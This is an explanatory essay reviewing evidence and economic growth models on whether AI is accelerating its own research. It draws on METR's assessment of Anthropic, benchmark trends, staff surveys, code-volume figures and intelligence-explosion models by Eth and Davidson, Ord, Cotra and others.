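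A temporary speed-up would still have a lasting effect. If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, instead of every seven, they would end up about ten times as long as they would have been, and would stay ahead by that factor after the old pace returned.

Popst adds that the index began rising faster at least 18 months before AI could have helped researchers much with their coding. If so, recursive self-improvement can't explain the change in 2024, though it may have had an effect since.

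One argument that task horizons will grow faster and faster doesn't depend on computing power. A model that can plan and correct its own errors well enough for a task of several weeks may need to learn little more to manage one of several months. Todd reports that many people expect this acceleration. A reader of his article objects that delivering a big feature in a few weeks doesn't make a junior programmer ready to run a project that takes years. Todd favoured more mundane explanations for the leap at Mythos, namely chance and an unusually large increase in training computation.

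Neither the slowdown nor a second speed-up had arrived by the middle of 2026, because Fable 5's score was almost exactly on the 14-point line. In simulations described in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the method behind the index reliably detected a doubling in the pace of improvement within two to three months. Real data are patchier, but if public models had started improving twice as fast early in 2026, some sign should have appeared by September.

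Even Zvi, who expects an intelligence explosion, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of improvement. Zvi's case for continuing acceleration relies on models that Anthropic has not released. With those included, METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

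That index is sensitive to the choice of models too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it several ways and found gains of 34.8 points a year for Anthropic's Opus models but 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay also suspects that such indices are biased towards straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. If so, Epoch AI's straight line is weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks.

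### Hard-to-grade work and uneven skills

All these measures rely on tasks that a computer can grade. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, because training depends on identifying which attempts succeeded. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to other work.

By early 2026, even the enlarged test set also had few questions left that were hard for the latest models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR responded in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that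 called for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered clearly useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This unevenness makes it hard to tell from a single number whether AI is near human level. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model might have a horizon of sixteen hours in software and ten minutes in another field, and the average would describe neither. Two AI models fix the ECI's scale, so it has no mark for human ability. A machine that can do nearly all intellectual work has to manage the fields where AI is weakest, and neither measure covers those fields well.

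## Studies of AI's effect on AI research

Benchmark scores can rise faster for many reasons, such as more chips, more staff or a better training method. Recursive self-improvement requires AI systems to speed up the work of building their successors, and benchmark charts alone can't establish that this is happening. Researchers have looked for the effect more directly in several studies. The best-controlled study is also the oldest and the least similar to research at a leading AI company.

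### Programmers with and without AI

METR ran that study, a randomised trial, in the spring of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the method. Sixteen experienced developers on mature open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their to-do lists, splitting up large jobs so that each task would take an hour or two. For each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers recorded their screens as they worked.

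Developers in a METR study took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had made them 20% more productive. METR chose at random on which tasks they could use AI, so they can't have caused the slowdown by saving the hardest ones for it. They knew when they were using AI, but because they thought it was helping, they had no obvious reason to slow down.

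The trial studied programmers who knew their own code very well and used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence of how AI affects programmers now. It also showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down, and this finding is more lasting.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* presented newer data on developers, but by then METR had a selection problem. METR researcher Thomas Kwa says developers had come to prefer using AI so strongly that METR could not run another randomised trial. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated that AI had roughly doubled their own speed.

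A trial can only include tasks that people are willing to do without AI. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. A trial of all the tasks would show a time saving of 25%. If the developer leaves out the tasks that AI helps with, the trial would show no saving. Better tools make this bias worse, because people become less willing to work without them.

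### Tests of research skills

Other tests measure how well AI does parts of the research itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison by Favaro and Clark of how well Claude and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Making one good decision is a much smaller task than carrying out a whole project, so this result doesn't show that Claude could replace the researchers.

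Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model has to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A model can time the code after every change and see immediately whether the change worked, but it has no such check when choosing what to study.

Neither test measures how much AI speeds up research that people still direct. An agent that can't carry out a project alone may save its users weeks of programming.

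### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on that question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the assessment on 5 November. Zvi quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training efficiency, computing power, headcount, staff surveys, code counts and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says they did not ask to try the unreleased models. Scripps News reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

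Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Some of the team disagreed.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October.

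A steeper rise on this index counts as acceleration in the strict sense, but METR's estimate compares two rates and is not evidence that the rate keeps increasing.

METR also asked how Anthropic's researchers use AI. It mostly assists them. Scripps News quotes METR's judgment that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that this could change soon. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

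The share of the work that AI does independently is growing quickly, at least by Anthropic's count. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that early in 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. This work may not have been important, so the figure is compatible with METR's judgment.

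METR did not find it likely that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms would halt progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

### How firm is the doubling?

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models. Alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. Rodriguez gives a more reassuring account, saying that METR tried other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models and nearly always got around two.

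The result also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before, and METR accepts that the company's early growth may have been unusually slow. In dprkay's discussion of METR's chart, the recent trend is 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 20, the same recent progress would be a speed-up of 1.45 times rather than 1.9. According to Rodriguez, the speed-up also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

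Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the chart differently. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay, who also expected a jump at Mythos, found that a jump fits the data quite well if the slope after it is 1.63 times the earlier one, but not if the slope stays the same. Both analyses still show some acceleration, but they suggest much less in the years ahead than the 1.9 figure would, because a company can't repeat a one-off jump without another very large increase in scale.

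The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. He is right, but this is also the published report's greatest weakness, because outsiders can check only the evidence on which METR relied least. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

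ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster." That reason is plausible, but it doesn't help readers judge the estimate. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who have seen the redacted evidence, are unsure how to combine it all.

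Some outsiders have tested the conclusion against public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but, by Rodriguez's account, came away convinced. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts METR's explanation of the speed-up but still finds the speed-up in Epoch AI's ordinary public index. So the evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic doesn't depend entirely on trusting METR, though any specific estimate of its size mostly does.

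Like the public benchmarks, the AECI covers only tasks that are easy to grade, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at messier work. Naam points to OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of these tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than it would have on METR's benchmark trend. Those figures come from a different company and cover only a few months.

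The index could also understate progress. METR notes that scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Models that already do well on a test have little room to improve their scores, so the test can show only a little of that kind of advance.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

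METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up. On the simplest reading, this means that if progress has doubled, it would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about the share. One interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace changed, and that AI's share has grown since. The timing fits reasonably well with AI having played a part, as Rodriguez notes that the pace changed at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

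nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation. The speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's doing, and Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025 and was about the same size. The industry's pace did not double twice. Each company had one doubling, so Anthropic's might simply be the reasoning speed-up arriving a year late.

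Rodriguez says that a new method, more staff or new data might have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. Reasoning models weaken that argument. Their faster progress has lasted about two years and began too early for AI's help to explain it, so a new way of training can evidently raise the rate of progress for a long time.

METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and on the computing power used for each kind of training. The data would help to separate the two explanations but are not public. If future scores show Anthropic's progress still getting faster, a single change of training method will be a much less likely explanation, and continued acceleration would be expected if help from AI is compounding. METR says there is already evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

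### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack emoji polls in October 2026, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. In a March survey about Mythos Preview, the typical answer was four times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold productivity gain would leave Anthropic indifferent between having AI and having no AI but staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and attending meetings. According to the article, the company was very unlikely to have reached that point.

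METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, criticising the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and citing its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

The error that METR measured in 2025 is too small to explain away a twelvefold gain. The developers in that trial thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed when the true figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.4. If a twelvefold gain were overestimated by the same factor, the true gain would still be more than eightfold. However, people may misjudge large gains by more than small ones.

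Much of the gap probably comes from what people count as work. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude was tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. An estimate of how long a week's output would have taken by hand includes the full time for these tasks, even though they weren't worth doing by hand.

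Even if the twelvefold figure for individuals is accurate, the company would not be twelve times as fast. If half of a project's time goes on staff work and half on waiting for computers to finish experiments, making the staff work 12 times as fast shortens the project to 1/2 + 1/24 of its old length, so it finishes about 1.85 times as fast. The polls and METR's estimate may therefore contradict each other less than they appear to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling overall progress would take a roughly tenfold labour uplift.

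### Eight times as much code

Lines of code can be counted without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in its early years, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware adds that the figures are unaudited and were published days after Anthropic filed to go public.

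Kwa worked out what eight times as much code would imply for labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective work. His simplest model is

research output = C^β × N^(1−β)

where C is the amount of code, N is everything else that researchers produce, and β is the share of their time that went on coding before AI. If C rises eightfold and N doesn't change, output rises by a factor of 8^β. With β at one half, that is the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

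This formula assumes a particular relation between code and other work. Extra code might be nearly useless unless researchers also do more thinking, or it might replace some of the thinking. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with different elasticities of substitution between the two:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
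| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because an eightfold rise in code already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on it, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much, which leaves them many extra hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their day on it, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same rise.

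The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa used one half throughout but acknowledged substantial uncertainty about that value. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

The lines of code may also be worth less than they used to be. Kwa notes that in METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they had it. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.8 times as wordy, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. The uplift is then between about 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. People also write programs they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page for monitoring their own experiments.

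Wordier code can't account for all of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, and Kwa's impression is that later models are not much wordier. He estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

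*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gave a lower figure than Kwa's. It put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times when it was written. Most of the growth in Anthropic's code came in the first half of 2026, so timing may explain part of the difference.

Labour uplift also speeds up research by less than the uplift itself, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as people. Kwa uses a formula that accounts for this to calculate that a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast overall. His calculation is for spring 2026, some months before the period in which METR judged that the pace had doubled.

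### Anthropic's own estimates

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic accepted that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by a factor of less than two. A private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to Scripps News. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used a doubling as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already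 reached the company's early-warning level.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. According to Rodriguez, the company then said in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguished this from full automation in a 30 November essay quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In his view, no AI system can yet create the next generation without people, though one "may be capable of it in the near future."

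## Mathematical models of research done by machines

As long as people do the research, its pace depends partly on how many researchers there are, and raising and training a new one takes more than twenty years. A machine that could do everything a researcher does would remove this limit, because a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed. If the copies found a way to run on half the computing power, the company could run twice as many. This is the same feedback as in Kremer's model of population and invention, with chips in place of farmland. It is the main reason people who expect explosive progress care so much about human-level machines.

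In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the chips that train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. They warned, however, that the first artificial researchers might be very inefficient. If a machine had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

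### Good's argument in premises

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, because designing machines is one of those activities. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines with human-level intelligence.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, meaning machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
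3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, meaning machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers expected each step to follow fairly soon after the last unless something prevented it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

Chalmers's argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. He defends it by repeating Good's reasoning that each machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still. But a long series of improvements need not add up to much. Suppose the first machine is 50% more capable than its human designers, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Capability rises from 1 (the human level) to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and never reaches 2. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but there is no explosion. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raises this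 possibility in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). To exclude it, Chalmers has to assume that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines, which nobody can establish by reasoning alone.

Walsh also objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. When he wrote, deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but this had not helped to improve deep learning itself. The distinction is sound, but AI now helps to build AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord lists cases in which it has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. It is still unclear how much each contribution adds.

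### When growth speeds up

Most recent studies of that question build on a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−b)·L^c

where A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. If b is above zero, each discovery makes the next one harder to find. The exponent c is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Dividing both sides by A gives

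growth rate of A = L^c / A^b

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as technology advances. Steady growth requires more and more researchers, as Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips.

Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, or how much research a machine can do per chip. If machines do all the research and the number of chips stays the same, L rises in step with A. Putting A in place of L gives

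growth rate of A = A^(c−b)

Progress accelerates if c is greater than b, slows down if it is smaller, and is exponential if the two are equal.

For example, suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year, compounded continuously. If c is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the growth rate is A^0.2, which doubles by the time A reaches 32, and A becomes infinite after five years. If c is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the growth rate is A^(−0.2). After five years, A has reached only 32, compared with 148 if growth had stayed at 100%, and its growth rate has halved.

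Evidence that each advance takes more work than the last does not rule out an explosion, because ideas get harder to find whether or not one occurs. The outcome depends on whether the work required rises faster than the supply of researchers. Near the threshold, a small change in either exponent changes the outcome, and Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too rough to tell the two outcomes apart there.

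He also points out that A in this model measures efficiency, so the amount of machine labour explodes, not its intelligence. Because machines could also work on becoming more intelligent, he treats the model as something like a lower bound on how fast progress could be.

### Eth and Davidson's estimates

Eth and Davidson combine the two exponents into one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In the model above, r is c divided by b, so an explosion requires r to be above 1.

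They illustrate this with a single artificial researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months.

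Estimates of r for real software come from comparing its rate of improvement with growth in the number of researchers. An analysis by Epoch AI put r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson then raised the figure to allow for improvements that such data miss, including new abilities, and settled on a range from about 1 to 4. The number of researchers is a crude measure of research, and the adjustments are educated guesses that could each double the result.

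The same method gives an r of about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI. But a high r matters for an explosion only if the technology can do the research itself. Progress in chips has not exploded, because people did most of the research and their number grew slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better chips helped engineers design the next ones. This created a feedback loop, but the chips were far from replacing the engineers.

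All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly. For a company with a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2, which spans the threshold. They think an explosion is reasonably likely in that case but are not confident.

Progress could be very fast for a while even with r below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year, which has been compared to a year of progress in the leading AI systems of the time, including the gains from more and better chips.

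### Chips for experiments

Eth and Davidson lower their estimate because researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If labour and experiments matter equally,

research input = L^(1/2) × E^(1/2)

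where E is the computing power available for experiments. With E fixed, a hundred times as much labour produces only ten times as much research. In the growth model, this halves c. The example that went to infinity in five years, with c at 0.6 and b at 0.4, now has an effective c of 0.3, and its growth slows down.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also makes experiments need less computing power. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, E rises along with A and the effective c goes back to 0.6. But this holds only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If they have to test ideas on models that use as much computing power as the latest ones, better software does not let them run more tests.

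The evidence is mixed on how well labour can replace experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, so small experiments can be very informative. But researchers may have found so many improvements because each increase in computing power made new methods worth trying, and a fixed stock of chips would end that supply of new methods. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour replaces experiments was inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results, though this would be expensive.

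Training data could also run short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection, among others, that AI might need millions of examples of people doing every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that limits on data would slow an intelligence explosion but would not stop progress from accelerating.

### Can the loop start before machines do everything?

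Suppose machines do 90% of the work in a research project instantly. People still need as long as before for the other 10%, so the project runs at most ten times faster. If machines do 99% of the work, the limit is a hundred times. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a more general result that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019. In their model, automating invention produces runaway growth only if machines take over every part of it. If people keep some of the tasks and those tasks matter enough, growth is steady.

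The tenfold limit assumes that extra automated work can't make up for a shortage of human work. But a researcher with poor judgment about which experiment to run might run them all. The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for some substitution between tasks. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses, the ceiling at 90% automation is about 370 times what the human staff could do alone, though reaching it would take practically unlimited computing power.

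The ceiling also rises each time machines learn to do another task. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli mainly objects that the basic model treats any shortage of talent as a shortage of researchers. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that machines can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by the tasks that still need people, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

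Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizons to estimate the returns on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The returns on efficiency are 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw the uncertain quantities at random. That share depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, and most of what is known about efficiency comes from a few studies whose estimates differ by a factor of ten. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none produce an explosion, while 85% do in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments, which would make an explosion less likely.

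In these models, human-level machines are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explosion. The feedback loop can start while people still do some of the research, and it can die out even after machines have taken over all of it if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

### The time around the loop

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple route to infinite growth in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that machines take over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years.

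Ord shows that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds of improvement keep getting shorter. In each round, engineers and machines design a new AI system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below a month, a year contains at most twelve rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however big the improvements are.

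Generation time also has to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit. Generations of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on all fit into a single year, and then even a small fixed improvement in each one is enough to take capability to infinity.

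Eth and Davidson had considered training time, since companies often spend months training a leading model. They suggested that a company could divide its efficiency gains between bigger models and shorter training. With a 30-fold gain, it could train a model in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much computing power. They concluded that training would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops are quick, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions, but he expects these to run out of improvements unless the slower parts of AI development also advance, such as chipmaking, where a new method can take decades to develop.

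Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while machines replaced people and shortened the loop, then settle into a much faster exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and eventually level off. He doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, so his result bears mostly on how long acceleration can last and how to recognise it. For instance, if an AI system's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would be acceleration in the strict sense, but continuing the pattern would never lead to infinity.

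A speed-up can be dangerous even without further acceleration. Ord notes that if machines made research ten times faster, the world would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. AI capability depends on both software and the computing power used for training. If training computing power is growing no faster than before, better software has to account for the whole speed-up. Suppose software and computing power each used to provide half the progress. For the total to double, software's contribution must rise from half the old total to one and a half times it, so software has to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

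Cotra then assumes that labour and computing for experiments are equally important, as in the square-root formula above. If AI doesn't increase the supply of computing, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates the uplift at perhaps ten times by now, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report.

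The squaring depends on the equal weights. The required uplift would be between 2.8 and 5.2 times if labour made up two-thirds of research input, and between 8 and 27 times if it made up one-third. The agreement with the staff's figure is therefore weaker support than it seems.

Cotra expects AI to speed up researchers more and more as it improves. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

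### Is the loop strong enough?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion soon. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but that paper reaches a less pessimistic result with the same model.

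Cunningham and colleagues assume that each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last. Without more people or chips, progress can keep its pace only if each doubling improves AI enough to double research productivity. They estimate that a doubling of efficiency adds about four and a half points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise productivity by about 15%. Using engineers' reports, they calculate very roughly that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises productivity by only about half, and the feedback loop has around 60% of the strength needed to keep up the pace. They add that the gain per point has been rising.

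The 15% threshold is uncertain because it is based on the assumption that total research effort triples each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than assumed, each unit of it produces less progress, and the loop needs more than 15% a point to sustain itself.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research greatly. If each gain in software leads to a further gain s times as large, and s is below 1, the gains add up to 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s). At s = 0.6, 60% of the strength the loop needs to sustain itself, software would eventually improve two and a half times as fast as without the loop. That is in the middle of Cotra's range, so the doubling at Anthropic does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Naam's estimate implies an s of 0.1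 to 0.2 and a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.25 times. Growth in training computing would add to these figures, because it also produces better artificial researchers. Naam was writing before METR published its findings. If METR is right that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up, his estimate looks too low for Anthropic.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They accept that AI progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs make an explosion less likely, but one could still happen, as the example with c at 0.6 and b at 0.4 shows. To rule it out, Garicano and Imas would have to show that the cost of progress is rising faster than AI can expand the research effort.

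### What the disagreement turns on

Cotra and Naam both believe that AI has to keep improving just to maintain the present pace of research. They differ on how much the next improvements will help. Cotra extrapolates from the recent rise in AI's usefulness, while Naam starts from the strength of the loop measured so far. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and a co-author call the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their model. They don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

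Researchers also disagree about how much work many copies can do together. Eth and Davidson's comparison with millions of top researchers assumes that the copies' efforts add up reasonably well. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from experiments that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but gives sharply diminishing returns on the hardest ones. In the growth model, this would mean a low c. His data come from present models and much smaller groups of agents, so his extrapolation to a billion agents is highly speculative. The assumption that a million copies resemble a million scientists is also highly speculative.

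The models also assume that the loop keeps its strength as AI improves, but it may not. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could speed up only some parts of AI development. For example, if software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, better programming can at most double the software's speed. Progress would speed up briefly, then slow because of the parts that AI had not improved. Alternatively, AI could learn to do the tasks that now hold research back, which would make the loop stronger.

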